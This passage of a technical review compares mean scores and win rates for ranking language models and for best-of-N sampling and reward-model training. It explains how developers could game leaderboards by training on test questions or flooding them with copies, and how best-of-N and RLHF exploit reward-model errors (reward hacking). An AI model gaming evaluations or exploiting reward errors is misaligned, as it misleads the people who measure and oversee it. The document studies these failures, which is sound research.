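Gordienko and colleagues report that HELM Capabilities, a 2025 version of HELM, ranks models by mean score. Its developers chose this over the mean win rate because the win rate depends on which models are on the list and can change sharply with small differences in score. If 20 models are within one point of each other on a task, a half-point gain can move a model past ten others. A mean score avoids both problems, provided the scores on different tasks are comparable.

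### Two ways to manipulate a leaderboard

Perlitz and colleagues warn that a developer could push a model to the top of a ranking by submitting many slightly worse copies of it. Gordienko and colleagues, who consider a different kind of cheating, find that the mean win rate is the hardest of four measures to manipulate.

Gordienko and colleagues look at developers who train a model on the test questions. They assume that this gives the model a perfect score on the chosen tasks and changes nothing else. For each model on a leaderboard, they then calculate the smallest number of tasks it would have to train on to reach first place. The medians were:

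| Ranking by | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

MMLU tests academic knowledge, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of reasoning tasks. Pairwise majority requires a model to match or beat each rival on at least half of the tasks.

An example shows why the gap is so large. Suppose a leaderboard has 100 models and ten tasks. The leader ranks first on every task with a score of 0.8. A cheating developer's model scores 0.6 on each task and beats 50 of its 99 rivals. If the developer trains the model on one task and it gets a perfect score, it is 0.2 ahead of the leader there, which offsets being 0.2 behind on another task. The model can therefore match the leader's mean score by training on five tasks.

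Under the mean win rate, a perfect score on a task counts only as first place. The leader still beats 98 of its 99 rivals on that task, so its win rate barely falls. On every task the cheating model has not trained on, its win rate is about 50 percentage points below the leader's. The cheating model has to train on all ten tasks to finish first overall.

The advantage is less clear for models that are already strong, which are the most likely to gain from cheating. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 of the 4,507 models could reach the top under the mean by training on at most five tasks, compared with about 22 under the mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. Finding the smallest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard for the mean win rate, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, but this gives little practical protection because ordinary software found exact answers for both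 benchmarks.

Gordienko and colleagues also keep the list of rivals fixed, so their results don't cover a developer who combines the two attacks. In the example with ten tasks, suppose the cheat adds 50 slightly worse copies of its model, all trained on the same questions. On the trained tasks, the copies lower the leader's win rate from 99% to 66%. On the other tasks, they raise the cheat's win rate from 51% to 67%. The cheat can now take first place by training on five tasks, the same number as under the mean. Whether the mean win rate gives extra protection therefore depends on controlling who can enter.

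The copying attack is a concern for open leaderboards. The 4,507 models in the BIG-Bench Hard data came from only 718 accounts. Keeping one model per account hardly changed the medians in the study, but it would block the simplest version of the attack. Copies don't affect a ranking by mean score, so a benchmark with open entry and well-protected questions has more reason to use the mean. A benchmark with public questions and a fixed list of models has more reason to use the mean win rate.

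### Steady models and specialists

The mean win rate can also rank a model first when it is not the best on any dataset. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) added an imaginary model to TabArena, a leaderboard that compares 27 models for making predictions from tables of data. The imaginary model came sixth on all 51 datasets, but ranked first by both Elo rating and average rank.

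An imaginary model that always places sixth out of 28 beats 22 of its 27 rivals on every dataset, so its mean win rate is 81%. Every real model did badly on enough datasets to score lower. Tschalzev and colleagues also tried an imaginary specialist that came either first or last on each dataset. Even when it came first on more than half of them, it missed the top ten on four of the leaderboard's five measures. Its mean win rate equals the share of datasets on which it comes first, so it would need to come first on 81% of them to match the model that is always sixth.

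The opening example, where the win rate favoured the erratic model over the steady one, had the opposite result because each model had only one rival. Against one rival, a terrible output counts as one loss, the same as a narrow defeat. Against 27 rivals, an output that loses narrowly to only the best model gets one loss, while an output that ranks last gets 27.

The mean score can rank these two models either way, depending on the size of the gaps. Suppose the steady model, in sixth place, is always 0.5 points behind the best, and the specialist is level with the best on half of the datasets. If the specialist is 0.8 points behind on the rest, it is only 0.4 points behind on average and has the higher mean. If it is 5 points behind on the rest, it is 2.5 points behind on average and the steady model has the higher mean. The mean win rate is the same in both cases.

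A steady model suits someone who needs one default and can't test it first, but someone who can try several models on their own data would gain more from a specialist. Tschalzev and colleagues found that nine of the 27 real models were clearly the best on at least one dataset. RealMLP, which ranked first when TabArena launched in 2025, was not one of the nine.

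## What each measure rewards when outputs are selected or models are trained on it

Developers use scores to describe finished models, but also to choose which output a user sees and to train the next version of a model. In both selection and training, the choice between mean reward and win rate affects what the model produces.

### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N outputs for the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. If ties never happen, we can calculate its win rate against a single output from the same model without knowing anything else about the scores. Draw N + 1 outputs, give N of them to best-of-N and the last one to its rival. Each output is equally likely to have the highest score, so the rival has it with probability 1/(N + 1), and

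win rate of best-of-N over a single output = N / (N + 1)

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is an upper limit when ties are possible. Model B in the opening example scores 7 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The best of many outputs from B almost always scores 7, but it ties with any other 7, so its win rate against a single output from B levels off at 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × ½ = 65%. Model A always scores 6, so it gains nothing from extra samples.

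The gain in mean score, by contrast, depends on the upper tail. Here are three models whose single outputs all average 5. The first has scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, the next has normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the last has a power-law tail, with the chance of exceeding x proportional to 1/x²:

| N | Win rate (all three) | Mean, even spread | Mean, normal | Mean, power law |
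|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 9.1 | 6.5 | 14 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 9.9 | 7.5 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 9.99 | 8.2 | 140 |

Going from 100 samples to 1,000 adds 0.9 percentage points to every model's win rate. It adds less than 0.1 to the mean of the evenly spread scores but about 96 to the mean of the power-law scores. A developer who cares about win rate would stop early in all three cases, while one who cares about the mean would keep sampling from the power-law model as long as each sample took little compute.

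Beirami and colleagues show that a win rate over the original model is the average percentile of the new outputs among the original model's outputs. The win rates therefore equal the evenly spread means divided by 10.

These numbers assume that the same scores are used to choose outputs and to judge them. If users disagree with the reward model, best-of-N's win rate by their standards can be much lower, but it can't exceed N/(N + 1).

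### Distance from the original model

Selection and training both make some outputs more likely than they were in the original model. Researchers usually measure the size of this change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL divergence = E[log(new probability of the output / original probability)]

where the average runs over the new model's outputs and the logarithm is natural. It is zero if nothing has changed. Developers try to keep it small so that the model retains its other abilities, and because a reward model is less reliable on outputs unlike those it was trained on.

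If outputs never tie, best-of-N multiplies the probability of an output at percentile u (on a scale from 0 to 1) by N × u^(N−1). The average logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs is the KL divergence from the original model. It equals log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.19 for N = 2, 1.40 for N = 10 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper limit. If model B has one output with each score, best-of-2 raises the chance of the good one from 70% to 91%, which is a divergence of 0.13. The divergence can't exceed log(1/0.7), or 0.36, however large N is, while the formula keeps growing.

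Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show that best-of-N gives essentially the highest possible win rate for its divergence from the original model. The highest win rate at a given divergence comes from multiplying each output's probability by e^(cu) and rescaling, where c is a constant and u is the share of the original model's outputs that the output beats. A short calculation shows that this ideal model would win 67.6% of comparisons at the same divergence as best-of-2, which wins 66.7%. The figures for best-of-4 are 80.4% and 80.0%, and for best-of-10 the gap is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

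The best reweighting for the mean uses the scores themselves instead of their percentiles, so it depends on how the scores are distributed. If they are normally distributed, the largest possible gain is √(2 × KL) standard deviations. Best-of-10 gains 1.54 standard deviations, compared with a maximum of 1.67 at the same KL, and best-of-1,000 gains 3.24, compared with a maximum of 3.44. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which the reward gained from both best-of-N and reinforcement learning also grew with the square root of the KL divergence.

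Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-N with sampling until an output passes a fixed threshold, which takes less computing power to reach the same win rate. If the threshold admits the top 20% of outputs, threshold sampling takes five samples on average and has a win rate of 90%. Best-of-N needs nine samples for the same win rate, but it stays closer to the original model, with a divergence of 1.31 instead of 1.61.

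### When extra samples make answers worse

A reward model can give a wrong answer a high score, and drawing more samples makes such an answer more likely to appear. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses this for questions with right and wrong answers, where best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one.

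Suppose a model is right with probability p, and a correct answer outscores an incorrect one with probability q. With two samples, both are correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p). So

accuracy of best-of-2 = p² + 2p(1 − p)q

This is higher than p whenever q is above one half. A second sample therefore helps when correct answers win most of their comparisons with incorrect ones, even if incorrect answers have a higher mean score. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and score 5, while incorrect answers score 4 nine times in ten and 40 otherwise. Incorrect answers average 7.6, but correct ones beat them 90% of the time, so best-of-2 raises accuracy from 50% to 70%.

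With many samples, the highest scores decide the result. In this example, accuracy peaks at 77% with four samples. With 100 samples, a score of 40 almost always turns up, and accuracy is below 1%.

The same thing can happen with normal scores if correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect answers have the larger standard deviation. The highest of N normal scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log N) standard deviations. Yano and colleagues set this equal for the two groups and solve for N:

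turnover N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for incorrect ones, the turnover is exp(1 / (2 × 0.25)) = e², or about 7 samples. This is only a rough guide to the best N. If half of the answers are correct, the exact accuracies are:

| N | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
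| 2 | 60.5% |
| 5 | 64.7% |
| 20 | 59.4% |
| 100 | 45.5% |

Best-of-N works best with five samples. With 100, it is less accurate than a single answer, although its win rate over a single answer is still 99% when judged by the reward model's scores, compared with 47.7% when judged by correctness. Switching between the mean and the win rate wouldn't reveal this problem, because the two always agree on pass-or-fail scores, so a developer needs a better judge.

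Yano and colleagues tested their analysis on 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming. They scored the answers with six reward models. Correct answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases, and in 71% of cases incorrect answers also had the wider spread, so the theory predicts that accuracy will eventually fall. Within the range they tested, however, overall accuracy kept rising:

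| Reward model | All problems, N = 32 | All problems, N = 8,192 | Hacked problems, N = 32 | Hacked problems, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (RewardBench 2) | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

"Hacked" problems are those where the researchers found reward hacking, with chosen answers that scored well but were wrong increasingly often. The group includes only these problems, so its falling accuracy doesn't show how common they are.

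The turnover formula helps explain why overall accuracy didn't fall. For Llama-3-8B's answers to school mathematics problems, the Skywork 8B model's rewards had a mean of 6.4 and a variance of 2.2 for correct answers, and a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 7.5 for incorrect ones. With these values, the turnover comes at about 125 samples. With a different reward model, RAMO, it would come at about 20 samples on the same set. But for Pythia-12B's answers to harder problems, the Skywork model's variances were 19 and 20, which are so close that the turnover would take far more samples than anyone could draw. These figures are averages over many problems, so individual problems can behave differently.

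Variance can also be misleading. On the school mathematics problems, scores from five of the six reward models had a longer tail on the low side, for both correct and incorrect answers. Very low scores increase the variance for incorrect answers but don't make any of them more likely to win, so the formula may predict a turnover too early.

Yano and colleagues also propose a rule for when to stop sampling. The rule fits two normal curves to the scores and treats the higher cluster as correct answers. After at least 32 samples, it stops if the lower cluster is wider and the estimated turnover has passed. With a limit of 8,192 samples and the Skywork 8B model, the rule used 28% fewer samples with almost no change in overall accuracy, at 39.4%. On the hacked problems, it raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, still well below the accuracy with 32 samples.

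### Is best-of-N optimal?

Two theoretical papers reach opposite verdicts on best-of-N, partly because one judges it by expected reward and the other by win rate. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, find it suboptimal. Sriraman and Block find it optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, if the developer chooses N well. Both compare best-of-N with a better target model, using samples from the original model and an imperfect reward model. Their assumptions differ in three ways:

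| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High expected true reward | High win rate over the original model |
| Reward model's error | Average squared gap between learned and true scores | Average error in comparing pairs of outputs |
| Distance to the target model | Average ratio of the target's probabilities to the original's | The part of the target's probability that exceeds M times the original's |

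Huang and colleagues write the reward model's average squared error as ε². Best-of-N then falls short of the target model's expected reward by at most about

C/N + √N × ε

where C measures the distance to the target, and constants and logarithms are left out. The C/N part shrinks with more samples because good outputs become easier to find. The other part grows because best-of-N can make any output up to N times as likely, including the ones that the reward model overrates. For example, if ε is 0.01, the reward model could overrate 1% of outputs by 0.1 and be right about the rest. The best of 100 samples could then be an overrated output as much as 63% of the time.

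With the best choice of N, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better in general. Their algorithm achieves a shortfall proportional to ε, which no algorithm can improve on. If ε is 0.001, the shortfall is 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for their algorithm, ignoring constants. The algorithm sets a cut-off and picks outputs above it with a probability proportional to how far they exceed it, so an overrated output is less likely to be chosen every time it appears. Unlike best-of-N, the algorithm also keeps its guarantee as the number of samples grows.

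Sriraman and Block prove a similar limit for the win rate. With the best choice of N, best-of-N matches the smallest shortfall that any algorithm can guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor. They explain that Huang and colleagues' difficult cases depend on rare outputs with high true rewards, which hardly affect the win rate. Suppose the best 0.1% of outputs have a true reward of 1, the next 0.9% have a reward of 0.1, and the rest have a reward of 0. An algorithm that always picks from the second group instead of the first gets 90% less reward, but its win rate over the original model falls only from 99.95% to 99.45%.

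The different verdicts depend partly on the choice of measure and partly on how far the target model departs from the original. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N is close to optimal even for expected reward if the target model never makes any output many times more likely than the original does. They expect this condition to fail for most language models, whose probabilities can differ by enormous factors. When rewards are pass or fail, expected reward and win rate are equivalent, and the two papers' conclusions agree.

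Both papers also find that drawing too many samples can be harmful. To address this, Sriraman and Block draw N outputs and return a random one from the top 1/M. With N = 1,000 and M = 20, they choose randomly from the best 50. By the reward model's scores, the win rate is about 97.5%, compared with 99.9% for the single best output, but drawing more samples no longer pushes the choice towards the most extreme scores. Sriraman and Block prove that Huang and colleagues' algorithm can be much worse than theirs on win rate, so each algorithm is best on the measure used in its own paper.

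These guarantees cover the worst case and don't predict how well a particular reward model will do. Sriraman and Block note that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better than the more complicated algorithm or needed fewer samples. The theoretical disadvantage is therefore more of a concern for tasks where a few outputs are worth far more than the rest.

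### Training on mean reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training usually maximises

mean reward − β × KL divergence

where a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Developers hope that this penalty will stop the model from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can fail if the scores are heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

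Their theorem says that if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any mean reward, however high, and any divergence, however small, some model has at least that mean reward and stays within that divergence. The trick is to make extremely high scores slightly more common. The table shows how this works for the power law used earlier, rescaled so that the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², and for an exponential tail, where the chance is e^(−x). In every row, the new model's mean reward is about 10 points higher than the original's:

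| Tail | Scores made more common | Their new share of outputs | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | above 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.04 |
| Power law | above 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.00007 |
| Exponential | above 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 |
| Exponential | above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 |

With the power law, the penalty for the same gain falls almost to zero as the chosen scores become more extreme, but with the exponential tail it stays at about 10 because high scores become rare so quickly.

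If the extreme scores are correct, this model is better on average. If they are errors, its mean reward is high although its outputs are no more useful than the original's. The win rate would barely change in either case. In the first row, 0.5% of outputs go from ordinary scores to extreme ones, which raises the win rate over the original model from 50% to about 50.25%.

The same problem affects selection. Kwa and colleagues suppose that a score is the sum of true value and an independent error with a much heavier tail than the true value. A very high score is then most likely due to a very large error, so as the minimum score for acceptance rises, the average true value of the accepted outputs falls back to that of an ordinary output.

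If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the best model's true value grows without limit as the penalty gets weaker. But Kwa and colleagues note that independence seems to fail in practice. The theorem for heavy tails shows only that harmful models exist, and whether training finds one depends on how it searches.

The researchers looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed. So were the scores that a smaller model, based on Pythia 1.4B, gave to 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was harder to classify.

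They also searched for inputs that Starling would score unusually highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. If Llama produced it 1% of the time, the mean reward would rise by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13. These results are consistent with other researchers' finding that reward-model scores have nearly normal upper tails. But both reward models are old, and scores based on money could have much heavier tails.

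Light tails don't prevent every kind of reward hacking. In Yano and colleagues' analysis, best-of-N can do worse than a single answer even when scores are normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues describe a more extreme failure, in which the mean reward can rise without limit while the penalty barely increases. They point out that a bounded reward prevents this. A win rate is bounded, since no output can earn more than one full win.

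### Training on win rates and percentiles

The same limit means that training on win rate gives little credit for improving outputs that already win almost every time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raising an output's score by one point always adds 1 to its reward, but its effect on the chance of winning depends on the starting point:

| Chance of winning before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
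|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |
| 99.9% | 99.96% | 0.06 |

Training on win rate concentrates on prompts where the model and the one it is compared with are closely matched. Progress raises the win rate little on prompts where the model nearly always wins or nearly always loses. This focus is useful if the remaining differences are matters of taste, but not if the model still makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of its answers.

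One solution is to use a stronger anchor, since a model that beats an old anchor 99% of the time may beat a newer one only half the time. Zhang and Ranganath describe training methods in which the anchor improves too, including one called Nash learning from human feedback. They also consider changing how much each win counts by averaging the logarithm of the chance of winning, so that going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. This gives more weight to prompts where the model almost always loses, but still gives little to improving near-certain wins. Averaging the log-odds instead restores the mean reward, if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

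Another approach is to train a model to imitate best-of-N, so that it needs only one sample per response. *BOND* trains a model to bring its output distribution closer to the best-of-N distribution. Gui and colleagues developed BonBon with the same aim, and report high win rates with little change to other aspects of the outputs.

This is a form of training on percentiles. With no ties, best-of-N produces exactly the model that maximises

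average log of the percentile − (1 / (N − 1)) × KL divergence

Only the order of the scores matters here, so one wrongly enormous score can't dominate training.

The disadvantage is that percentiles also discard the size of the differences in reward. Suppose one prompt's outputs all score between 6.00 and 6.01, while another's range from 0 to 10. Training on percentiles gives both prompts equal weight, although the differences on the first may be only noise in the reward model. Training on mean reward would focus on the second prompt.

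Training on people's preferred outputs has a similar effect. A developer can show judges pairs of outputs from the same model, then train the model to imitate the winners. Zhang and Ranganath prove that if the imitation is perfect,

win rate over the original model = ½ + 2 × variance of the outputs' average chance of winning

where the variance is over the original model's outputs to a prompt, averaged over prompts. If judges are perfectly consistent and never declare a tie, the variance is 1/12 and the win rate is 2/3, the same as for best-of-2. If half of the outputs win 60% of the time and the others 40%, the variance is 0.01 and the win rate is only 52%. A model whose outputs are all equally good can't improve this way.

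### A direct comparison

Zhang and Ranganath also compared models trained on the mean with models trained on the win rate. They started with Pythia-2.8B and two sets of conversations, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and treated a separate judge model's preferences as the true ones. They trained on win rate, its logarithm and its log-odds, with four strengths of KL penalty and three ways of estimating preferences, for 72 combinations in all. They measured each trained model's win rate over its starting point.

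Training on log-odds with a Bradley-Terry reward model is ordinary training on mean reward. Its results compare with those for the plain win rate, using the same reward model, as follows:

| Data | β | Trained on mean reward | Trained on win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 0.001 | 70.5% | 65.7% |
| Helpful and Harmless | 0.01 | 63.9% | 64.6% |
| Helpful and Harmless | 0.1 | 69.4% | 69.9% |
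| Helpful and Harmless | 1 | 54.6% | 51.7% |
| OpenAssistant | 0.001 | 62.1% | 62.0% |
| OpenAssistant | 0.01 | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| OpenAssistant | 0.1 | 66.7% | 54.3% |
| OpenAssistant | 1 | 58.5% | 50.4% |

Training on mean reward did better in six of the eight cases, even though win rate was the measure of success. Some of the differences are well within the margin of error. When training used the true preferences instead of a reward model, the plain win rate did better than the log-odds in seven of eight cases. The plain win rate also did better in five of eight cases when training used a judge model that compared outputs directly.

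This reversal may have a practical cause. Ordinary mean-reward training required scoring only the model's own output, while the other versions compared that output with one output drawn at random from the original model. One lopsided comparison could have a large effect on training with log-odds, but not on training with the plain win rate.

No combination raised the win rate above 70.5%, and the worst lowered it to 33.8%. Neither a perfect source of preferences nor a weak penalty reliably helped, although in theory they should have produced much better models. The best predictor of a model's win rate was how far training had reduced its own loss, whichever objective it used. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that successful optimisation mattered more than the choice of objective, and recommend repeating training with different random seeds.

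That conclusion comes from one small model, and the researchers compared the results only by win rate. A model trained on the plain win rate could have had a lower mean reward than the other model and still scored better in this test. The experiment also used ordinary conversations, so it doesn't show which objective would work better when a few outputs are worth far more than the rest.
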